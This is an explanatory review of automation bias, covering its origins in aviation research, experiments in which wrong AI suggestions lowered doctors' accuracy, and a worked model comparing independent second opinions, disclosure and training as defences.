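# Second opinions, AI-use disclosure and training as defences against over-trust in automated advice

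## Automation bias and the three defences

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over other evidence, including one's own correct judgement. Psychologists first described it in aircraft cockpits, but it now concerns anyone who makes decisions with a machine's help. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) names health care, law and public administration as high-stakes fields. Institutions try to guard against the bias in three main ways: they ask for an independent second opinion, require people to disclose their use of AI, or train people to resist bad advice.

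In a hypothetical case, a radiologist reads screening mammograms with software that scores each image for signs of cancer. On one image she notices a small, faint mass and leans towards calling the woman back for more tests. The software scores the image as normal. She looks again, decides the mass is probably ordinary tissue, and clears it. The clinic sends the woman a normal result, and nobody examines her again until her next screening, perhaps two or three years later, or until she feels a lump. By then the tumour has grown and is harder to treat. Experimenters have put radiologists in nearly this position by giving them false AI suggestions on mammograms, and the radiologists' accuracy fell.

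When the radiologist gave up her correct answer, she made a commission error, which means acting on automated advice that is wrong. If the software had put no mark on the image and she had missed the mass because she only glanced at the unmarked areas, she would have made an omission error, which means missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. The harm to the patient is the same, but the difference matters when designing a defence, because wrong advice gives the radiologist something to dispute, whereas a missing mark gives her no cue that there is anything to check.

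Over-reliance means accepting automated advice that is wrong, but people can also under-rely on it by rejecting advice that is right. Older research on automation uses the terms "misuse" and "disuse" for these two errors. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace under-reliance to overconfidence in one's own ability, discomfort with machines, and distrust after a machine has made a visible mistake. Researchers call the habit of ignoring accurate recommendations "algorithm aversion".

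Automation bias is easily confused with trust and complacency. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on something because one expects it to perform well, whereas reliance is a behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the two can differ, since a person may accept advice she half distrusts in order to save time. Complacency means monitoring the system less closely. It often leads to omission errors, but automation bias can occur without it, as when a radiologist studies every image carefully and still defers to the score at the end.

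### Where the idea came from

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the underlying difficulty before anyone had named the bias. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing mainly about industrial process plants, where designers automated the work because they thought human operators were unreliable, then left the same operators to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Skills also fade without use, so the operator is out of practice just when the plant malfunctions and running it takes more skill than usual.

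If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell whether a given decision is correct, and can judge only whether it looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also doubted the standard remedy of making operators keep a written log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She knew of one plant with the opposite problem, where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual.

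Some recent evidence supports the worry about fading skill. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced. A clinic can only get an independent second opinion from someone who can still detect tumours unaided.

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research in the 1990s. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpits", in which computer displays replace most of the dials, on simulated flights where they could make both kinds of error. The paper defines the bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This means that the pilot takes a mental shortcut by reading the computer's message instead of the instruments.

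In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka measured how much relying on an automated aid harms performance. Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told them that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map never did.

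The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events. Students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, so the events were easy to catch unaided. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six, even though gauges they knew to be accurate contradicted the aid.

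The students guessed that the aid gave notice of 81% of events, when it actually gave notice of 94%. They followed it even though they underestimated its reliability, so blind faith does not explain their behaviour well. This is a good reason to measure what people do with advice as well as how much they say they trust it. The students were earning course credit, however, and no lives were at stake.

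Researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), explained both in terms of attention. They found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention. On this account, people stop watching a display or give too little weight to contrary evidence because their attention is elsewhere.

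Automation bias persists with newer tools. Bengio and colleagues report evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Ibrahim and colleagues searched a public database of 1,339 AI incidents for cases in which people had relied on a system without adequate checking. The yearly number of these cases rose between 2015 and 2025, and their share of all incidents did not decline. These figures are a rough guide at best, because three language models labelled the incidents and the database covers only those that people reported.

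### Why people defer to a machine

The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort, and an aid that is usually right makes that effort feel unnecessary. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

They were also less likely to correct it if they held favourable views of AI, which suggests a second cause, the belief that the machine is more likely to be right than they are. Skitka also found that students who agreed that the aid made them more accurate committed more errors of omission (a correlation of 0.44, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and commission (0.59). This belief is hard to argue against because it is often true. The aid did make the students more accurate on most events.

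Workload also contributes, as Parasuraman and Manzey found for complacency, but it cannot be the full explanation. Both groups of students had the same joystick task, and the group without the aid missed almost nothing. A busy person has to give something less attention, and the task the aid covers is an obvious choice.

Another possible cause is shared responsibility. People tend to make less effort in a group than alone, an effect called social loafing, and they may treat a machine as another member of the group. In Skitka's data, commission errors correlated most strongly (0.66) with students' agreement that the aid let them off-load responsibility. Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, say that over-reliance typically arises without any intent to off-load responsibility. The two findings may be compatible, because a person can feel relieved of a duty without having decided to drop it.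 Skitka's 39 students answered the question after the task, so their answers cannot show whether the feeling came before the errors.

How we explain over-trust affects which remedy we choose. Alberdi (2009) warns that over-trust often looks like "complacency" when the real cause is a more complex process of deciding under uncertainty, which depends on the case, the person's skill and the computer's design. If so, a course that tells people to be more careful will help those who were careless but do little for a careful radiologist who faces an ambiguous image and reasonably treats the software's score as evidence when it happens to be wrong.

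### What each defence is meant to do

Training acts before the radiologist sees the image, a second opinion after she has decided, and disclosure when someone else receives her work.

A second opinion is supposed to catch the error. An independent second opinion is a judgement formed without seeing the AI's answer or the first person's. The clinic could get one by sending the mammogram to another radiologist without the software's score or the first reading. If she sees the score and her colleague's decision when she opens the file, she is making an informed check, a review by someone who has already seen the answer. The wrong score can then mislead her as it misled her colleague, and her colleague's agreement gives her a further reason to accept it. A second person may add very little under these conditions. In an experiment with two-person crews, Skitka found that having a partner watch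 the same display made no difference to the errors.

Informed checks are quicker than independent ones, and a checker who can see the work can look for particular faults, such as a court case that does not exist. Working separately also does not guarantee independence, since two radiologists with the same training may both overlook the same faint tumour.

Arbitration is the step that settles a disagreement between two readers, or that reviews a proposed positive finding before anyone acts on it. In the workflow that researchers call AI-as-adviser, the AI makes a recommendation and one person then accepts or rejects it, so there is no separate judgement to disagree with. In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge separately, and a second person settles any disagreement.

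An AI-use disclosure is a statement by the person responsible for a piece of work that AI was used in it, and for what. It doesn't correct errors, but it is supposed to tell others where to look for them. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who submitted a brief with six case citations that a language model had invented. A note about the model might have prompted the court to look the cases up sooner. This defence works only if people disclose their AI use and readers have the time and skill to check the work, and do check it. A judge or editor who instead marks down everything with an AI label will reject sound work along with the unsound. Some institutions ask for a verification certificate instead, a signed statement that the content has been checked, whatever tool produced it. But a signature may not prove that the signer checked the content properly, since Bainbridge's operators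 copied down numbers without taking them in.

Training is supposed to make the first person harder to mislead. Trainers can explain how an aid fails, or let people practise on cases where it does. A related measure, cognitive forcing, adds a step to the work that makes people think before they can accept advice, such as recording their own answer. Bainbridge pointed out long ago that the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators see so few failures. Bainbridge also pointed out that if trainers make the system fail more often to keep operators alert, the operators stop trusting it.

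### Counting both kinds of mistake

That second difficulty applies to all three defences. Anything that makes people more suspicious of wrong advice may also make them more suspicious of right advice, so a fair test has to measure both effects.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct decision | Under-reliance: correct advice lost |
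| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: an error goes through | Wrong advice caught |

Omission errors fit the table only if no alert from the system counts as advice that nothing is there. Rejecting wrong advice guarantees a correct decision only when there are two possible answers. When there are more, as in diagnosis, a doctor who rejects a wrong answer may still choose another wrong one.

In a made-up example, each scan has two possible readings, and an AI is right on 90 scans out of 100. A radiologist accepts 87 of the 90 right readings and 7 of the 10 wrong ones, so she makes 10 errors: 3 from rejecting right readings and 7 from accepting wrong ones. After a course on automation bias, she accepts only 3 of the wrong readings but also only 80 of the right ones, so she makes 13 errors. A study that counted only over-reliance would report that the course had more than halved it, and would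 miss the rise in total errors.

Skitka's results show the same trade-off in real data. Students with the aid gave 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 for those without it. They gained about eleven correct responses over the unaided group on the 88 events where the advice was sound, but lost about two on the silent events and about four on the wrong instructions, for a net gain of five. Teaching them to ignore the aid would have removed every commission error, but also that net gain. Students who took the good advice and stayed as alert as the unaided group on the other twelve events would have scored about 95, so a perfect defence would have added roughly six correct responses.

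We therefore learn little from how often people agree with an AI unless we also know when the AI was right. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) developed measures that go beyond agreement and applied them to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions. Along with automation bias, they identified "self-anchoring", in which people stick to their own first judgement.

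Total errors can mislead as well, because one kind of error may be far worse than the other. Medicine therefore measures both sensitivity, the share of true cases that a test or reader catches, and specificity, the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. If 10 women in 1,000 have cancer, a reader who clears everybody is right 99% of the time but has a sensitivity of zero. A reader with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity finds 8 of the 10 cancers and calls back 99 healthy women. A reader who defers to software loses sensitivity when it wrongly clears an image and specificity when it wrongly flags one.

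Whether a second reader raises or lowers both figures depends on how the clinic combines the two opinions. Suppose the second reader is as good as the first and their mistakes are unrelated. If the clinic recalls every woman whom either reader flags, sensitivity rises to 96%, but the number of healthy women recalled also rises, from 99 to about 188. If it recalls only women whom both readers flag, that number falls to about 10, but sensitivity drops to 64%, which is worse than with one reader.

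## How wrong advice changes expert decisions

Experimenters measure over-reliance by giving people some wrong advice and seeing how their decisions change. Most of the recent experiments involve doctors, who read images or work through written cases. Wrong advice lowered accuracy in nearly all of them, but the reported effects range from 7% of decisions to a fall of 60 percentage points. Much of that range comes from how the researchers set up the task and counted errors.

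### False suggestions on medical images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the researchers said came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so the radiologists had some reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

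When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of images correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% in the least experienced group, from 81.3% to 24.8% in the middle group, and from 82.3% to 45.5% in the most experienced. The least experienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was, an error that sends healthy women for further tests.

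These falls are the difference between the radiologists' accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice. They don't show how the radiologists would have done alone, a gap the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Suppose the least experienced group would have rated 60% of the images correctly without help. Then the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points, and the right ones raised it by 20. The 12 images with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the rest.

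In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 brain scans. They read every scan both with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The software was a commercial product, and its mistakes were real. On ten of the scans, it had marked at least one harmless vessel as an aneurysm.

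Without the software, the three trainees rated these harmless spots "certainly not an aneurysm" 19 times out of 30. With the false marks on the screen, they did so only 7 times and recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. The three most experienced radiologists gave that rating 19 times out of 30 both with and without the false marks.

The software also helped the trainees. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though with so few readers that fall could be due to chance. Most of the radiologists thought missing an aneurysm was much worse than raising a false alarm, and by that standard the trainees were better off with the software, despite its false marks.

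Omission errors can be just as large. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that the radiologists gave these cases less visual attention, which supports the view that omission errors begin with where people look.

None of these figures shows how many correct judgements experts gave up, because measuring that requires each expert's unaided answer to the same case. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Laboratories need this estimate because a genetic test can miss a mutation when the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts judged 20 images alone, then the same images at least two weeks later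 with predictions from a working AI model. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, since direct DNA sequencing requires about that share of tumour cells.

In 67 of the 560 aided readings, an expert moved an estimate across the 25% line to agree with the AI. This corrected a mistake in 29 readings and overturned a correct judgement in 38, or 7% of all aided readings, so these switches did net harm. The AI still brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. Without time pressure, the typical error shrank from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7.

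Some of the 38 reversals may have nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who estimates 24% one day may well estimate 27% two weeks later, and we can't tell from this experiment how often that happens because no group repeated the task without AI.

### Automation bias, or any wrong information?

Training doctors to evaluate AI output might help them resist its errors. Qazi and colleagues tested doctors with such training in Pakistan in 2025, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got recommendations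 in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 20. Using the advice was optional, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups used it.

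The 14 points are an average over all six cases. If the planted errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the gap on those three was about 28 points. Twenty hours of training clearly did not make the doctors immune. But the trial can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had taken it. (The same team has since tested a prompt to think again, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.)

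Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial may not have measured automation bias, because any wrong information misleads doctors. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may make the same mistake as one who reads it in a chatbot's answer. If so, the 14-point difference reflects the effect of wrong information, whether or not it comes from a machine.

A third group of doctors could settle this if they received the same planted errors, word for word, as the opinion of a human colleague. The objection would be right if they followed the errors as often as doctors who received them from an automated system, but if they followed them less often, the difference would be due to automation.

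A group with no advice would show how far the errors pulled doctors below their unaided level. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) included such a group in an earlier trial with sound advice, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. If sound advice added as little in Pakistan, nearly all of the 14 points were a drop below the doctors' unaided level. This is only a guess, though, because the doctors and cases were different.

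Some evidence counts against the objection. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far each pathologist moved from their unaided estimate towards the AI's, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The average was 0.51, compared with about 0.3 in earlier research on advice, so the pathologists may have given the AI more weight than they would give a colleague. But the tasks differ, and a sensible person should move roughly halfway towards independent advice.

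Who is right affects which defence to choose, though it makes no difference to the patient. If doctors follow any confident answer, labelling it as AI-generated may not protect them, and informed checks are risky even when no machine is involved.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors sometimes find out whether the advice was right, and we hope they then stop following a bad system. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

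The classification did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Yet the physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but they gave 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest.

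In the second experiment the drug had no effect, as 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The other 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero.

Following the labels changed the evidence the physicians saw. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, against about 14 of the 30 others, because more of the "highly sensitive" patients got the drug. A physician who compared those totals would think the labels were right. She would have to compare only the treated patients in each group to see that 70% of them recovered in both. The second experiment was harder still, because a physician had to compare treated with untreated patients, and at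 the average treatment rate she would leave only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

Neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their rating of this system's reliability had a detectable effect on the share of patients they treated with the drug. A hospital could therefore miss doctors who need protection if it relied on asking them how much they trust AI.

It is understandable that these physicians followed the labels, because they knew nothing about the disease and so had no knowledge to set against them. Nobody told them whether the system had passed any tests, and in a hospital it would be reasonable to assume that it had. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels could have been sensible, but they find it worrying that the physicians' final ratings also ignored the recoveries. The study recruited its participants through an online survey platform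 and had only their word that they were doctors.

The same team had found this pattern earlier among members of the public, without describing the classification as AI. The classification still misled people, which lends some support to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

A radiologist who is unsure about an image can order another scan or ask a colleague, but only if she recognises that she is unsure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how AI affects this step in five experiments with 3,132 non-experts recruited online. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers deliberately used a language model that got nearly all of these questions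 wrong.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the AI declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Without money at stake, people with AI answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for those without. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI averaged 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for those without.

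The drop in correct answers is the most telling result, because it means that some people must have given the AI's answer instead of one they knew or could have worked out. If the AI had only led people to guess when they would otherwise have declined to answer, wrong answers would have increased but correct answers would not have fallen.

In three of the experiments, the researchers also offered some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining to answer. Where people could choose whether to consult the AI, these incentives made them consult it less often, for example on 4.5 of six questions instead of 5.3. The incentives also raised their accuracy, from 10% to 17%, from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14%. People without AI still did better, answering between 27% and 33% of questions correctly.

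Paying people for accuracy did much less to bring back "I don't know" answers. With AI available, people declined between 2% and 8% of questions when they were paid for accuracy, and 1% or 2% when they were not. Paid participants without AI declined between 21% and 41%. In the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, the average person who saw it would have lost about 39 cents out of a possible 60 under the payment rule, while the average person without AI would have lost about 4 cents.

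It is unclear how far this carries over to professionals. The stake was only ten cents, the questions were about film trivia rather than medicine, and people may be right to stop saying "I don't know" when their adviser is usually right. However, there is a hint of the same effect on confidence among experts. Pathologists in a study by Rosbach and colleagues rated their confidence at 3.64 out of 5 with AI and 3.30 without it.

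### Why the rates differ so much

The 7% rate among pathologists and the 60-point fall in accuracy among inexperienced radiologists can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. Rosbach and colleagues divided the overturned judgements by all 560 aided readings, including those where the AI was right or the expert was initially wrong. Dratsch and colleagues reported accuracy only on the images with wrong suggestions.

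We can convert the mammography result to roughly the same measure. Wrong suggestions made up 12 of the 40 images, or 30%, so a 60-point fall in accuracy on those images means a loss of correct answers on 18% of all readings. For the most experienced radiologists, whose accuracy fell 37 points, the loss is 11%. These figures probably overstate the harm, because they treat accuracy with right advice as the radiologists' normal level. Even so, the conversion shrinks the gap between radiologists and pathologists from about eightfold to less than threefold, and the rate for the most experienced radiologists is not far from the pathologists' 7%.

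**Experience.** The pathologists were also senior, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) show how much seniority can matter. They gave 20 radiology trainees 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Each case had two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with a wrong one, and each trainee saw only one version. The difficulty of the cases therefore can't explain the results.

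Early-stage trainees chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was sound and 45.3% when it was wrong. For trainees in their last years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. The senior trainees seem to have noticed the bad estimates, since their median confidence in the AI dropped from 5 out of 5 to 1, while the early-stage trainees' median dropped only from 4 to 3.

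But experience doesn't always protect people. The physicians who treated the invented disease had more than ten years of practice on average, and they followed the worthless labels anyway. Experience probably helps when it gives doctors their own answer to compare with the machine's, which it couldn't do for an invented disease. The most experienced radiologists reading mammograms did have relevant knowledge, but they still misread more than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions. The groups are also small, with only three radiologists at each experience level in the aneurysm study.

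Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, but they point out that such pathologists may also reject good advice.

**Answering first.** The pathologists had already judged every image alone, so they may have remembered some of their answers or felt surer of their own view. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) left much less time between the first judgement and the advice. They asked 94 radiographers and radiography students whether X-rays of the arm and hand showed an abnormality, then gave them the AI's feedback and let them change their minds. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong. So people can still do worse after seeing bad advice, even if they have already committed to an answer. A direct comparison would be needed to tell whether they do better than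 people who see the advice straight away.

Rosbach and colleagues put a ten-second countdown on half of the images. Experts abandoned a correct judgement after seeing the AI's prediction in 19 of 280 readings with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. With only 38 reversals, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in the rate. The errors in those cases were larger under time pressure, with final estimates 27.8 percentage points from the truth instead of 19.4. The experts also gave the AI's prediction more weight with the countdown, averaging 0.54 instead of 0.48.

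Haste is not necessary for the effect, in any case. The doctors in the Qazi trial had more than 12 minutes per case.

**How often the advice is wrong.** This varied widely between the experiments.

| Experiment | How often the advice was wrong | Own answer first? | What the main figure compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 images | No | Right and wrong suggestions |
| Kim and colleagues | False marks on 10 of 20 scans | In a separate session for some scans | The same scans with and without AI |
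| Rosbach and colleagues | Sizeable errors on about half of the images | Yes, at least two weeks earlier | Overturned judgements and all aided readings |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases | No | Flawed and unaltered advice |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Half of the cases | No | Sound and wrong estimates for the same cases |
| Rainey and colleagues | 9 of 21 examinations | Yes, immediately before | Answers before and after feedback |
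| Marcoccia and colleagues | Nearly every answer | No | People with and without AI |

Frequent wrong advice can mislead people more often, but it also gives them more chances to notice the errors. Rainey and colleagues found that trust in the AI fell between the beginning and the end of their study, although each person saw only three examinations. None of these experiments varied the error rate while holding everything else constant, so we can't say how much of the difference between their results is due to the error rate.

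### What the experiments cannot show about practice

Because the researchers chose how often the advice would be wrong, their results do not show how many patients are harmed. If a clinic's software were wrong on 2% of images instead of 30%, and radiologists responded to each error as they did in the mammography experiment, the software would cause about one misreading per hundred images. But radiologists might be more likely to miss each error when errors are that rare, as Bainbridge's warning about reliable systems suggests.

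Newer models make fewer errors, but it is less clear that this changes how people react to an error. When Marcoccia and colleagues tested three more advanced models on their film questions, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. A person who had seen those correct answers would have had good reason to believe the wrong answer to the hardest one.

Planted errors may also be easier for doctors to reject than real ones. The wrong risk estimates that Dusunceli Atman and colleagues used differed from the sound ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, and a senior trainee may easily spot a mistake of that size. Real software may make more of its mistakes on images that people also find difficult. The false marks in the aneurysm study were on loops and small branches of blood vessels, which can look like aneurysms.

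Written cases leave out much of what doctors normally use. The trainees read descriptions of images but never saw the images. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient again, look up earlier scans or wait for another test, and so will catch some wrong decisions before they do harm. But real work also adds pressures that a simulation lacks. Two of the radiologists in the study by Kim and colleagues said they would feel compelled to follow up the software's marks for legal reasons, even when they doubted there was an aneurysm. Radiologists with perfect judgement would still defer to the software for this reason.

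Sánchez classes the evidence of harm from the mammography experiment and the Qazi trial as a "signal", meaning that it comes from single studies or from designs with important gaps. Sánchez contrasts this evidence with large trials in real clinics, including a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. The AI in that trial also made mistakes, and the result already includes any harm they caused. The benefits were larger, but the result does not show how many cancers radiologists missed because the software had scored the image as normal.

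## When an independent second opinion improves accuracy: the model and its test

A second opinion can correct errors only if the second person is right in some cases where the first was wrong. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) worked out how often this happens in a hybrid confirmation tree, where a second person settles disagreements between the first person and the AI. They also compared the tree with using AI as an adviser.

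### How accurate the tree should be

Suppose each case has two possible answers, such as cancer or no cancer. Let h be the share of cases that a person gets right and a the share that the AI gets right, and assume for now that their mistakes are unrelated. The tree can reach the right answer in three ways:

- The first person and the AI are both right, so they agree and the case closes. This happens in a share ha of cases.
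- The first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person sides with the first: h(1 − a)h.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right, and the second person sides with the AI: (1 − h)ah.

The tree's accuracy is the sum of the three, ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah.

If people are right 80% of the time and the AI 85%, the three terms are 68%, 9.6% and 13.6%. The tree is then right in 91.2% of cases, more than either the person or the AI alone. It needs a second person only in the 29% of cases where the first person and the AI disagree. A majority vote of three equally accurate people would be right in 89.6% of cases and take nearly twice as much human work.

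In the remaining 3% of cases, the first person and the AI are both wrong. With only two possible answers, two wrong judgements always match, so the case closes without further review.

The formula for AI-as-adviser also uses r, how often people accept right advice that contradicts their own judgement, and w, how often they accept wrong advice that contradicts it. If nobody changes a judgement that the AI agrees with, accuracy is ha + h(1 − a)(1 − w) + (1 − h)ar.

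The two formulas differ only in what happens after a disagreement. In the tree, someone new judges the case and is right 80% of the time. With AI-as-adviser, the first person has to work out whether she or the machine is wrong. In this example, she would match the tree's accuracy if she accepted contradictory advice 80% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong.

Across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people accepted only 20% of the wrong advice that contradicted them, but also only 34% of the right advice. The tree's tiebreakers fell short of the ideal too, siding with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right but rejecting it in only 47% of those where it was wrong. That 47% is slightly worse than tossing a coin, probably because cases that mislead an AI tend to be hard for people as well.

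The table applies these rates to the example. Each entry is a percentage of all cases.

| First judgements | Share of cases | Tree, unrelated errors: right | Tree, measured rates: right | AI-as-adviser, measured rates: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 12 | 9.6 | 5.6 | 9.6 |
| AI right, person wrong | 17 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 5.8 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
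| Total | 100 | 91.2 | 85.7 | 83.4 |

The last two columns are only illustrative, because the measured rates are averages over ten quite different tasks. For four of the datasets, the researchers also had to infer how often people accepted advice by comparing a group that saw the advice with one that did not.

Still, the tree beats the AI by less than one point at the measured rates, compared with 6.2 points when errors are unrelated. Two extreme cases help to explain why. If the second person always made the same mistakes as the first, the tree would be right 80% of the time, no better than one person. If the second person always made the same mistakes as the AI, the tree would be right 85% of the time, no better than the AI. To reach 91.2%, the clinic needs a tiebreaker whose errors are unrelated to those of the first person and the AI.

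### When the AI would do better alone

The tree overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it. This corrects an error if both people are right and the AI is wrong, which happens in h²(1 − a) of cases. It introduces an error if both people are wrong and the AI is right, which happens in (1 − h)²a of cases. The tree therefore beats the AI alone only while the first quantity is larger, which we can rearrange as:

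a/(1 − a) < (h/(1 − h))²

The left side is the AI's odds of being right, and the right side is the square of a person's odds. A person who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, which square to 16 to 1. The break-even accuracy for the AI is therefore 16 out of 17, or 94.1%. If the AI were right 97% of the time, adding two such people would lower accuracy to about 95%.

The break-even point depends heavily on how accurate the people are. It is 84.5% if they are right 70% of the time, 94.1% if they are right 80% of the time, and 98.8% if they are right 90% of the time. These figures assume that errors are unrelated. With the measured tiebreaker rates, the break-even point for people who are right 80% of the time falls to about 86.6%, though those rates would probably change as the AI improved.

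Some AI systems are already too accurate for the tree to improve on them. In a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested the method on six datasets covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. The tree beat a majority vote of three people in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But the AI alone beat the tree in all six, even on rearrest, where it was only slightly more accurate than people.

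*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* describes a more extreme example, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and groups of intermediate and senior physicians were given 40 cases. The model was right in 36. In the other four, most physicians in both groups were also wrong before they saw any AI output. Letting a majority of either group overrule the model could therefore have introduced errors but not corrected any, although individual physicians may have diagnosed some of those four cases correctly.

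As AI systems improve, it becomes harder to justify adding a second person on the grounds of average accuracy. An institution may still have good reasons to want one, such as needing somebody to answer for the decision or fearing a rare failure that past test results would not reveal. The formula does not support those reasons.

### Why the first person must not see the AI's answer

In the example, the person and the AI agree in 71% of cases, and they are right in 95.8% of those. The AI alone is right 85% of the time, so independent agreement is a good reason to be more confident.

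Now suppose the first person sees the AI's answer before she judges the case. She copies it with some probability and otherwise makes up her own mind. The second person still judges independently. The companion paper uses a similar copying probability to model related decisions.

| How often she copies the AI | Her own accuracy | They agree | Right when they agree | Tree's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
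| Never | 80% | 71% | 95.8% | 91.2% |
| In half of cases | 82.5% | 85.5% | 89.5% | 88.1% |
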